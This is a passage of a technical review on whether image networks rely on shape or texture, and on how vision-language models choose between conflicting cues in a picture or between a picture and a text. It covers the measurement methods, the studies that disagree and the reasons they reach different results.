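| Two kinds of strong distortion | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% |
| Stylised photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% |

Adversarial training uses pictures with small changes calculated to mislead the network. The newer recipe made the network more accurate on corrupted photographs but slightly lowered its shape bias. The two networks with the highest shape bias did worse on corrupted photographs than the original network.

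Across all 48 networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. Gavrikov and Keuper found no such regular pattern for the other tests. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, which makes sense because these lack the usual textures. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% did best on such pictures.

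The relation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy depends on which networks one compares. When Hermann and colleagues compared 16 designs trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper kept the design fixed, varied the training, and found that the more accurate networks had a lower shape bias. Neither correlation shows that a preference for shape makes a network more or less accurate.

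What the network has to recognise also matters. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters covered a wider area, a change that earlier work had linked to shape bias. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network probably needs the coat to tell them apart. Sawada and colleagues did not test either network on conflict images, so their results bear more directly on filter design than on the cue-conflict score.

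### Recent classifiers

Ordinary classifiers still tend to favour texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical shape bias of networks at 20 to 40%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly followed texture on a new set of small conflict images, and that guiding their training with language shifted them markedly towards shape.

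Lu and colleagues raised shape bias much further by imitating the development of human eyesight. The training pictures were blurry, low in contrast and almost colourless at first, then became clearer on a schedule based on measurements of people from birth to age 25. The shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 34% to 90%, slightly above the average of 88% for children aged four to six. A milder version had a shape bias of 70% and was a little more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%), so a higher shape bias does not have to reduce accuracy.

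Networks trained in this way were also more robust. One was about twice as accurate as the standard network under severe noise, blur and bad weather. Mummadi and colleagues' objection to the original claim applies here too, because training on degraded pictures may help a network classify them whether or not it makes the network rely on shape. When Lu and colleagues tested the three changes separately, the contrast schedule increased both shape bias and robustness the most, which is compatible with either explanation.

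A high shape-bias score does not guarantee success on other tests of shape. Lu and colleagues used pictures of natural scenes whose parts together form a larger, abstract shape. A standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs identified it in only 14.3%, although such training produces a high shape bias. The most shape-biased of their own networks reached 36.2%.

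The score can also change a great deal without any change to the network. In 2023, researchers used the image generator Imagen as a classifier and found a shape bias of 99%. They suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They tested a large open version of CLIP, which had a shape bias of 60% on the original conflict images. Its score rose as they blurred the images more, because the blur weakened the texture cue, just as fainter elephant skin did for the invented classifier.

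The people in the original experiment may also have received a weaker texture cue. They saw small images for a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues note that human vision filters out much fine detail at such short exposures. Part of the difference between people and networks could therefore come from how much texture reached each of them. In support of this, a moderate blur also made the model's mistakes more like people's, raising their agreement from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

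## Why later tests of shape and texture disagree

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 retested the claim that convolutional networks rely on texture, and their conclusions differ. One found that the networks depend mainly on shape. Another used a similar method and found that they depend more on texture, and a third argued that they do not see shape. The researchers used different pictures and scores, and did not all mean the same thing by "shape".

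### Texture in the background

Style transfer changes the texture of the whole picture. In the image of the cat with elephant skin, the skin also covers the space around the cat, so the texture cue takes up more of the picture than the shape cue does. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They masked out the background so that the texture appeared only inside the object's outline, and shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks. The gain was about as large as that from training a network on stylised photographs, although only the test had changed.

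Because shape scores can rise in this way even when a network recognizes shape no better, Doshi and colleagues built a test in which texture doesn't help. An image generator produces 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same local patterns, so only the arrangement of the tiles distinguishes the animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

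ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the 72 pairs. BagNets, which cannot relate distant parts of a picture, solved between 1% and 6%, so the seams between neighbouring tiles do not reveal the answer. Vision transformers let any part of the picture directly influence any other, and some did far better, but this design alone did not guarantee success. A transformer trained to label photographs solved 23.6% of the pairs. Another of the same type and size, trained to match pictures with text, solved 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

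Training on stylised photographs had a large effect on shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to disregard texture without learning to use the arrangement of an object's parts. Across the 86 networks, the anagram score and shape bias correlated moderately, at 0.64. The anagram score predicted how well a network handled noise better than shape bias did (correlations of 0.81 and 0.62).

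### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues made the same objection to the background texture and added two more. Style transfer kept the colours of the source picture and pieces of its outlines, so the texture cue contained more than texture. An image with a chair texture, for example, shows recognisable parts of chairs. They also suspected that the response screen had encouraged people to answer by shape, because its 16 icons were silhouettes.

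Geirhos and colleagues' own results support the objection about the background, since networks favoured texture less when the texture filled only the object's outline. The effect of the icons is still unknown. Burgert and colleagues used written category names and added a "not clear" button, but they showed people no conflict images.

Their experiment measured how much classification depends on each cue, rather than which cue dominates. They took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and degraded one cue at a time. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up what they call local shape, the contours of an object's parts. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but leaves most strong edges sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.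 Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the images. The table gives accuracy on the degraded photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
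| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, and nearly three quarters when images were cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy in the shuffling test.

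This conclusion depends on counting local shape as shape. If "shape" means the arrangement of the whole object, weakening texture reduced the standard network's performance slightly more than disrupting shape did.

In people, too, one cue can dominate without their depending on it much. In the 2019 experiment, people followed shape in about 96% of the conflicts they decided by shape or texture. In this test, they lost only 3% of their accuracy when the nine pieces were shuffled, and 2% when texture was weaker. Either cue alone was nearly enough for them, as it was for the invented classifier of cats and elephants.

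Shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet, and these might lower a network's score even if it doesn't rely on the original shape. Burgert and colleagues checked this by drawing the edges of a shuffled picture over the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the shuffled pieces. The lines accounted for about half of the drop, although they also interrupted some real contours. A more modern convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffled pieces, so the artificial edges explain little of its drop.

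Other checks did not change the ranking. The researchers had counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted its top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, still far below the 84% for texture. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, 88% of the categories lost more from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from the filter. They also removed two cues at a time, in case one had been compensating for the loss of the other. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained.

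The ranking changed with the task. A ResNet-50 that classified aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and ResNet-50s that classified medical images depended more on colour. Fields and residential areas have distinctive surface patterns but no standard outline, so texture is a useful cue for recognising them.

### What the conflict score counts

Kim and colleagues tested whether people and networks could recognise both cues in the 2019 conflict images. They had 22 people name the shape and the texture in a sample of the images. People named the right shape 78% of the time and the right texture 42% of the time. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, agreement between their answers was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This supports the suspicion that people's high shape bias partly reflects textures they found hard to identify.

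The shape and texture cues also overlapped. Kim and colleagues compared how accurately networks recognised each category in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Categories whose shapes were easy to recognise in the conflict images tended to be easy in edge drawings too, but not in silhouettes. The shape cue therefore seems to test local contours more than the overall outline. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape pictures, which suggests that the textures retained some shape. Burgert and colleagues had raised this objection after inspecting examples, and the correlations give it some quantitative support.

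The list of permitted answers can also distort the score. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but the usual conflict score is computed only from labels in the experiment's categories. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture with a cat's shape and a dog's texture. If "rabbit" is not on the list, this counts as a shape answer, even though the network's first choice matched neither cue.

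Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks, on average, named the shape for 4% of the conflict images and the texture for 21% when all labels were available. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. These figures imply very different shape biases:

all labels: 4 ÷ (4 + 21) = 16%

restricted labels: 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

Such a jump would be a serious problem for the score, but it does not appear in the results for individual networks. ResNet-50's shape bias rises only from 19% to 22% with the restricted list, and the mean for the 14 convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues list rises from about 17% to 19%. Calculating the score from average accuracies can't explain the gap, even though it gives more weight to networks with more cue-matching answers. With the restricted list, only one of the 14 networks has a shape bias above 30%, and it is at 50%, so no plausible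 weighting brings the average to 40%. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but those for individual networks suggest that restricting the labels usually has a modest effect.

The choice of labels can still greatly affect the measured shape bias of unusual networks. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 90% over all labels and 74% over the restricted list.

Kim and colleagues finally object that the ratio does not show absolute accuracy. To avoid all these problems, they made 6,000 new pictures from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape and are shown as white outlines on a black background. The other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive surface and are shown as rearranged patches cut from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks,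 with all 1,000 labels available, identified an average of 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

The new score also gives partial credit. For each picture, it takes the position of the right label in the network's full ranking and divides 1 by that number:

sensitivity to a cue = average of (1 ÷ rank of the right label)

A correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second, and 0.01 if ranked hundredth. Shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture. Reporting the two sensitivities separately avoids the ratio's main weakness.

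On these pictures, a standard ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. BagNet-9 scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as one would expect of a network limited to 9-pixel patches. The network with strong adversarial training had a conflict score that suggested a strong preference for shape, but it was less sensitive than the standard network to both shape (0.43) and texture (0.50).

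Each of the new pictures, however, shows only one cue, with no conflict. The experiment therefore measures cue strength, and its "shape preference" compares two single-cue controls. The invented classifier also recognised each cue alone almost equally well, yet it followed texture in most conflicts. ResNet-50's even balance on the new pictures is therefore compatible with its preference for texture on the old ones. The comparison also depends on the categories, because the shapes and textures come from different objects. A harder set of shapes would have shifted every network's result towards texture.

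Kim and colleagues validated their test by comparing 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Their test showed a shift towards shape for the kinds of training they expected to promote it, and the 2019 images showed this shift less consistently. They report that Burgert and colleagues' suppression method did not show the expected pattern either. This counts against the suppression method only if training that changes how well a network recognises shape must also change how much it depends on shape in ordinary photographs. The expected shifts also disappeared when Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture. They take this as a reason to choose distinctive categories, but it also limits how far their results apply to the rest of ImageNet.

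### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues accepted suppression as a way to measure dependence but argued that Burgert and colleagues had not made a fair comparison. A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing because it relies more on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information that identifies the object.

Burgert and colleagues' measurements give grounds for this worry. They checked each operation with image statistics scaled so that an untouched photograph scores 1. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture score, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape score. These two numbers aren't directly comparable either, since the texture score is based on fine detail and contrast and the shape score on the alignment of edges. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its shape score, even though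 the object in it stays the same.

They wanted a common scale for the damage, and based it on how well the categories separate. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions. From the original photographs, they then calculated a space in which pictures of the same category lie close together and different categories lie far apart. They placed the degraded pictures in this same space and calculated:

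separability = scatter between categories ÷ scatter within categories

degradation index = 1 − (separability of degraded pictures ÷ separability of originals)

If the scatter is 60 between categories and 20 within them, separability is 3. If blurring changes these figures to 45 and 30, separability falls to 1.5 and the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the categories are as separate as before. On this view, the comparison is fair when the loss of texture and the loss of shape have the same index.

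Jiang and colleagues varied how much they weakened texture and distorted shape, and compared five convolutional networks where the indices overlapped. All five lost more accuracy when texture was weakened than when shape was distorted. The researchers conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

Matching may not be what reversed it. Jiang and colleagues had also replaced both operations. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which smooths edges along with everything else, and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture as if it were on a rubber sheet. Before matching anything, they tested both at one representative setting. The percentages of accuracy that the networks kept were:

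| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |

Before matching, four of the five networks already lost more from blur, though for MobileNetV4 the difference is only about one percentage point. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. For ResNet-50, the new operations alone had reversed the order. Burgert and colleagues' standard version kept 80% of its accuracy after the bilateral filter and 28% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the network, but modern training does not explain the change. Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet-50 also kept more accuracy after the filter (87%) than after the shuffle (62%).

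The new operations probably favour the opposite conclusion. Gaussian blur damages shape as well as texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it left 0.66 of the shape score, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy networks lose under blur may therefore come from the loss of contours. Grid distortion bends contours but keeps an object's parts connected and roughly in order. It reduced one of the shape statistics almost to zero, yet ResNet-50 still recognised most of the objects. That statistic may exaggerate the damage here, as it did for the photograph shifted by five pixels.

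Jiang and colleagues had reasons to give up shuffling, which creates false edges and mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background. But they changed both the operations and the way to compare them. A simple experiment would separate the effects of these two changes by calculating the index for the original filter and shuffle, adjusting their strengths until the indices agree, and checking whether the verdict still reverses.

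The index measures the loss of separability for one set of hand-designed features, which may differ from the loss of information that a network could use. Those features record where patterns occur, so distortion could raise the index by moving patterns that a network would still recognise. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but this does not remove the dependence on the features. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, photographs and features they used.

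### Conflicts without a textured background

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that networks have not been shown to be free of texture bias. Kayyam criticises the 2019 images for their textured backgrounds and the suppression experiments for removing each cue only partly, and proposes much simpler images, with the texture only on the object and a neutral background.

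Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels. In these pictures, squares always contain stripes and circles always contain dots, so either cue is enough to tell them apart. The objects vary randomly in size and position, so a network can't use location. Kayyam then tested the networks on four kinds of pictures: familiar pairings, shapes with the textures swapped, shapes without texture, and textures that filled the whole picture.

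The networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed, but mostly followed texture when the textures were swapped. They also recognised texture alone more accurately than shape alone, so the single-cue and cue-conflict tests agreed. These results answer part of the objection about backgrounds, since they show that networks can follow texture over shape even when the texture is confined to the object.

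The experiment does not make the two cues equally strong, though. In such a small picture, a circle and a square of similar size differ mainly near the corners, while stripes or dots repeat across the whole interior. The better performance on texture alone suggests that texture was simply the stronger cue, and the texture-only pictures also contained more texture than the training pictures did. A larger circle with a faint pattern might have produced the opposite result.

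Kayyam argues more broadly that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more or different training data will not remove it. Convolutional filters process small regions, and later stages discard precise positions. As evidence that architecture matters, Kayyam changed a convolutional network so that fewer of its units were active at once, and its answers matched the shape more often. The change did not help on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

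For comparison, Kayyam also tested a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters and no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. It too recognised texture alone better than shape alone. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the preference for texture, and the pictures themselves are a likely source.

### Which findings conflict

Several of these results are compatible, and differ mainly in whether they call local shape "shape" or "texture". A network that recognises bottles by their necks would answer "bottle" when shown a cat covered in the 2019 experiment's texture of crowded bottles, and the experiment would count this as a texture answer. Burgert and colleagues would say the same network relies on local shape. The abstract of Kayyam's *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* likewise attributes most evidence for shape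 bias to "local fragments".

They also agree about the arrangement of whole objects. The standard ResNet-50 solved few of the anagrams, and it kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine pieces of a photograph were rearranged. The rearrangement result would be weak evidence by itself, because people kept 97% of theirs. But people did better on the anagrams than even the best networks, which only approached human performance. So people can use the arrangement when they need it, while ResNet-50 mostly cannot.

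A model can favour texture when cues conflict and still depend heavily on shape. The two measures sometimes rise together. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network whose training emphasised edges gave more shape answers to conflict images and also lost more accuracy when the researchers shuffled pieces of a picture. The paper still treats the two tests as complementary, and the human results show why neither can replace the other.

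Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues contradict each other. Both measure dependence using similar sets of 800 photographs and some of the same network designs, but they rank shape and texture in opposite orders. Neither ranking is secure, because one comes from operations of unequal strength and the other from operations that may have spared shape and damaged both cues at once. ResNet-50 does seem to lose a good deal of accuracy from damage to either cue.

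The claim that architecture fixes the bias conflicts with more of the evidence. Training on stylised photographs made ResNet-50 favour shape when shape and texture conflicted, and modern training greatly reduced its dependence on local shape. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the pictures change. The anagram results give this reply some support, since stylised training did little to help networks use the arrangement of parts. But they do not show that architecture is the obstacle. Two transformers of the same design scored more than 50 percentage points apart on the anagrams because they were trained differently, and no one has yet shown that a convolutional network could not improve in the same way.

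## Conflicting parts of a picture in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. An image encoder, often a version of CLIP, converts the picture into a series of vectors called visual tokens, and a language model processes these together with the question. Experimenters can therefore change the question without changing the network or the picture. If dominance is a fixed trait of a model, rewording the question should make little difference.

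### Asking for shape or texture

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models on the 2019 images whose shape and texture conflict. They asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories as lettered options. The 19 models that kept to this format had shape biases between 48% and 74%, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

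Much of this preference for shape seems to come from the encoder. The version of CLIP inside many of these models had a shape bias of about 60% when it classified the images by itself. Of 11 vision-language models compared with their own encoders, five had a higher shape bias and six had a lower one, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Adding a language model evidently changes the shape bias, but in no consistent direction. Training an encoder on captions does not guarantee a preference for shape, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 21%.

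Asking the models to identify "the primary texture" lowered their shape bias somewhat, while asking for "the primary shape" often had little effect. To find wordings that shifted the bias more, the researchers had another language model repeatedly rewrite the question, telling it the shape bias and accuracy that each version produced. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective wordings lowered shape bias from 68% to 49% or raised it to 72%. The search used the same images as the final measurement, so part of this range may come from fitting the wording to those images.

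People are not much more flexible on this task. In the 2019 experiment, people who had to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%. Changing the picture affected InternVL-Chat far more than changing the question. Adding noise raised its shape bias to 92%, and shuffling small patches lowered it to 6%, but both changes work by destroying one of the cues.

### Seven conflicts

Shape and texture might be unusually hard to separate by instruction. Gavrikov and colleagues (2026) built seven other conflicts from photographs of single objects, such as cats, clocks and boats. In the three spatial conflicts, the objects stand side by side, one above the other, or partly overlapping. In another, the word printed over an object names a different object. The colour conflict uses three grey pictures as the red, green and blue layers of one image.

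The remaining two conflicts rely on the fact that any picture is a sum of striped patterns. Broad stripes, or low spatial frequencies, produce blurred areas of light and dark, while fine stripes produce edges and detail. The frequency conflict combines the broad stripes of one picture with the fine stripes of another. Each pattern has a strength, called its amplitude, and a position, called its phase. The last conflict combines the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another.

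The test used 16 categories in every possible ordered pairing, so a cat appeared on the left as often as on the right. With seven images per pairing, each two-way conflict had 16 × 15 × 7 = 1,680 images. The colour conflict had 10,080. Models chose from all 16 categories, listed in shuffled order. Ten people classified each image, mostly on their phones, and chose from eight. Giving one model eight options instead of 16 changed its scores by less than four points, so the different number of options for people and models probably matters little.

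The table gives the score for one cue in each conflict, as a share of all answers that matched any cue. The last column covers the four models the researchers studied most closely.

| Conflict | Score for | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Left | 51.2% | 47.2–72.2% |
| Top or bottom | Top | 50.5% | 34.8–69.1% |
| Foreground or background | Foreground | 59.5% | 51.9–55.3% |
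| Red, green or blue layer | Green | 71.2% | 47.1–60.9% |
| Low or high frequency | Low | 79.5% | 42.1–60.4% |
| Amplitude or phase | Phase | 97.4% | 99.4–99.9% |
| Object or printed word | Object | 67.5% | 56.7–93.4% |

The models favoured the same cue as people in the foreground, colour and phase conflicts, but they shared no other pattern of preferences. They differed most when an object conflicted with a printed word. The score for the object ranged from 29.4% to 99.0% across the study's 15 models and rose with model size. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, mostly followed the word, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose the object in 96.5% of these conflicts.

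The gap on low frequencies may reflect viewing conditions more than preferences. On a small screen, fine detail is hard to see. When the researchers allowed one model, Gemma-4-E4B, fewer visual tokens per image, so that each covered a larger area, its score for low frequencies rose from 42.1% to 80.5%, about the same as the human score. The scores also depend on where the experimenter divides broad stripes from fine ones. The study set the dividing line at 15% of the maximum frequency. At 5%, the four models almost always followed the fine detail, and at 30%, they followed the broad stripes in more than 92% of conflicts.

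### How close each decision was

The bias score records only the winner of each conflict. Gavrikov and colleagues added a second score, which they call cue fairness, for how evenly a model spreads its probability over the cues in a single image. They take the probability of each cue's category and divide it by the total for all the cues, which gives that cue's share. With *N* cues, the score is:

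evenness = 1 − *N* ÷ (2(*N* − 1)) × (sum over the cues of |share − 1/*N*|)

Evenness is 1 when the cues have equal shares and 0 when one cue has the whole share. With two cues, it is twice the smaller share. For example, an image shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.45, "dog" 0.30 and all other options 0.25. "Cat" and "dog" have 0.75 between them, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the evenness is 0.8.

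The bias and evenness scores can support opposite conclusions about a model. A model that always gives the left object a share of 0.51 has a bias of 100% towards the left and an evenness of 0.98. Another might give 0.99 to the left object in half of the images and 0.99 to the right object in the rest. Its bias of 50% makes it look undecided, but its evenness is 0.02 because it strongly favours one object in every image.

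Real models come closer to choosing one cue on each image than to splitting evenly between the two. Gemma-4-E4B followed the low frequencies in 42% of conflicts, but its evenness on these images was no more than about 0.05. On average, the winning cue had about 98% of the probability that the two cues shared. Which cue won depended on the image, presumably because some objects are easier to recognize than others when blurred. Evenness was higher for the seven spatial conflicts, but no model came near an equal split on any of them.

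A model can answer confidently without having discarded the losing cue, because a modest advantage in the evidence can become near certainty in the output. The 2024 study has somewhat better evidence that the model discards the losing cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options for only 17.7% of the images, so the losing cue usually did not rank second.

### What instructions could change

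For the 2026 study, the researchers again used a language model to search for wordings that favoured each cue, but this time they searched on 16 categories and tested on 16 others. The next table shows how often the target cue won with a neutral question and with the best wording. It also shows the effect of learned "steering tokens", which the researchers tested on two of the models, and how well a probe could identify the objects from the model's activations.

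| Target cue | Neutral question | Best wording | Steering tokens | Best probe accuracy for the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.8–52.8% | 100% | 98.9–100% | 96–99% |
| Printed word | 6.6–43.3% | 98.5–99.6% | 97.7–98.4% | 96–99% |
| Background | 44.7–48.1% | 53.5–68.1% | 96.9–97.3% | up to 86% |
| Low frequency | 42.1–60.4% | 56.5–67.5% | 98.8–99.3% | up to 72% |
| High frequency | 39.6–57.9% | 47.9–66.7% | 87.4–98.7% | up to 72% |
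| Blue layer | 10.0–20.3% | 12.9–29.0% | 17.0–29.7% | up to 49% |
| Amplitude | 0.1–0.6% | 0.2–3.5% | 0.1–0.8% | up to 62% |

Whether a printed word dominates depends on the question. Gemma-4-12B followed the word in 6.6% of conflicts when the question was neutral and in 98.7% when the question asked for the word. The neutral score describes what the model does when the prompt doesn't indicate which cue matters, but it also varies with the wording. Across ten neutral prompts that mentioned none of the cues, Qwen3.5-9B's score for the object ranged from 68.8% to 99.0%, although the object was dominant with all ten.

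Wording had much less effect on foreground and frequency, and almost none on amplitude. Averaged over the models, asking for the amplitude object raised the share of answers that matched the amplitude from 0.3% to 2.2%, and the share that matched neither cue from 4.1% to 28.6%.

Worked examples were even less effective than instructions. Five solved items came before the question, all with answers that followed the target cue. Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object 95.4% of the time, whether the examples favoured the bottom object or the top one.

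To find out why, the researchers asked the models to state the rule behind the examples. For foreground, colour and frequency, the models almost never could. For printed words, they named the rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations, but followed the word in only 2.5% to 39.1% of the conflicts when answering the test items. A model can therefore state the rule behind the examples without applying it.

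### Weak cues and low-ranked cues

A model can favour one cue over another because it gives that cue more weight, or because it barely recognises the other. An instruction can correct the weighting, but it cannot select information that never reaches the language model. The probes suggest that such missing information explains several of the failures. Instructions worked almost perfectly when a simple classifier could identify both objects, and poorly otherwise.

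Amplitude is the clearest case, because the models never mentioned the amplitude object when asked for a caption. The amplitude cue had little chance of determining their answers under any instruction, so a score of over 99% for phase does not mean that they compared two objects and chose one. Single-cue controls would test this more directly by checking whether anyone can name an object from its amplitudes alone.

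Foreground and background fit the explanation less well. The models' captions usually named both objects, so the models could recognise them, but they had difficulty choosing the one in front or behind. A probe that could identify both objects but not their order would be right about half the time, and the best probe was right 86% of the time. The visual tokens therefore contained much information about the order, but the models made little use of it when following the instructions.

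A low probe accuracy is also weaker evidence than a high one. Each probe learned from about 1,200 images (3,600 for the colour conflict), and its input was usually around a million numbers or more. A classifier with more training data, or one that could combine the numbers in more complex ways, might recover more information.

The steering tokens show that some of the missing information could be recovered from the picture. They are 32 learned vectors that pass through the image encoder alongside the picture, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers trained a separate set for each target cue, again on categories that did not appear in the test. When the target was the background or the low frequencies, the tokens made the model follow it almost every time, whereas instructions had done so barely more than two thirds of the time.

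The tokens change what the encoder produces, so they may work by strengthening the target cue rather than by changing how the language model ranks it. They also act as extra input to the language model, and the results do not separate these two effects. The results therefore do not show that the models could have used the background all along with the right prompt. The tokens failed for amplitude and mostly failed for red and blue. A stronger push towards the colours in InternVL3.5-8B raised the scores to over 90%, but 12% to 28% of the answers then named objects that were not in the image.

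### A picture against a passage of text

Studies in which a picture contradicts accompanying text have the same ambiguity between weak and low-ranked cues. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a picture, a question and a false description that supported another answer. On everyday photographs, counting only the conflicts in which a model's answer matched either the picture or the description, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the description in 86% and Claude Sonnet in 10%. The researchers called the general tendency to follow the text "blind faith in text". Instructions did little to change it; Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

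By contrast, instructions about printed words succeeded. The later models may follow instructions better, and "focus on the text" is vaguer than asking which option matches the word in the image.

Sometimes the source that a model's answer doesn't follow is still easy to decode from the model's internal representations. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired pictures with false captions and asked four models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Two models tended to name the pictured object even when asked about the caption, while Qwen2.5-VL often named the captioned object when asked about the picture, on sets of very small pictures. Yet on the set of photographs for which the paper gives detailed probe results, the probes recovered both objects with very high accuracy.

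They then multiplied by ten the output of a single attention head, one of the many components that move information between positions in the network. This made Qwen2.5-VL better at reporting whichever source the question asked for on nearly all the sets of pictures. At least part of this model's failure was therefore in selecting information that was already available.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of each source from the weight it receives. They measured a model's preference between two answers with the question alone, with the text added, and with the picture added. The change from the question alone is the evidence from that source. They then fitted one weight for each source:

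preference with both = initial preference + (text weight × text evidence) + (picture weight × picture evidence)

The units are log-odds, the same scale as the support in the invented classifier of cats and elephants. Suppose a passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. On its own, the passage provides 6 units for "grey" and the picture 2.5 units for "blue". If the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and the picture a weight of 1, the text contributes 3.6 units and the picture 2.5. The difference of 1.1 units gives the model a 75% chance of answering "grey", even though it gives more weight to the picture.

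On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the text even though it gave the text only 0.675 times as much weight as the picture. The evidence from the text was 2.88 times as strong, so the text contributed about 1.9 times as much as the picture (0.675 × 2.88). On scanned documents, where a legible page is very informative, the same calculation gives 0.95, and the model leaned towards the picture. Text has an advantage in such tests because it states the answer outright, while the model has to interpret the picture. A high rate of following text is therefore poor evidence that a model gives text more weight.

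The researchers fitted the weights on items with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict each model's preferences when both were degraded. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. A rule that followed only the more confident source did much worse, and letting the sources interact barely improved the predictions. So these models seem to blend the two sources, even though the final answer names only one.

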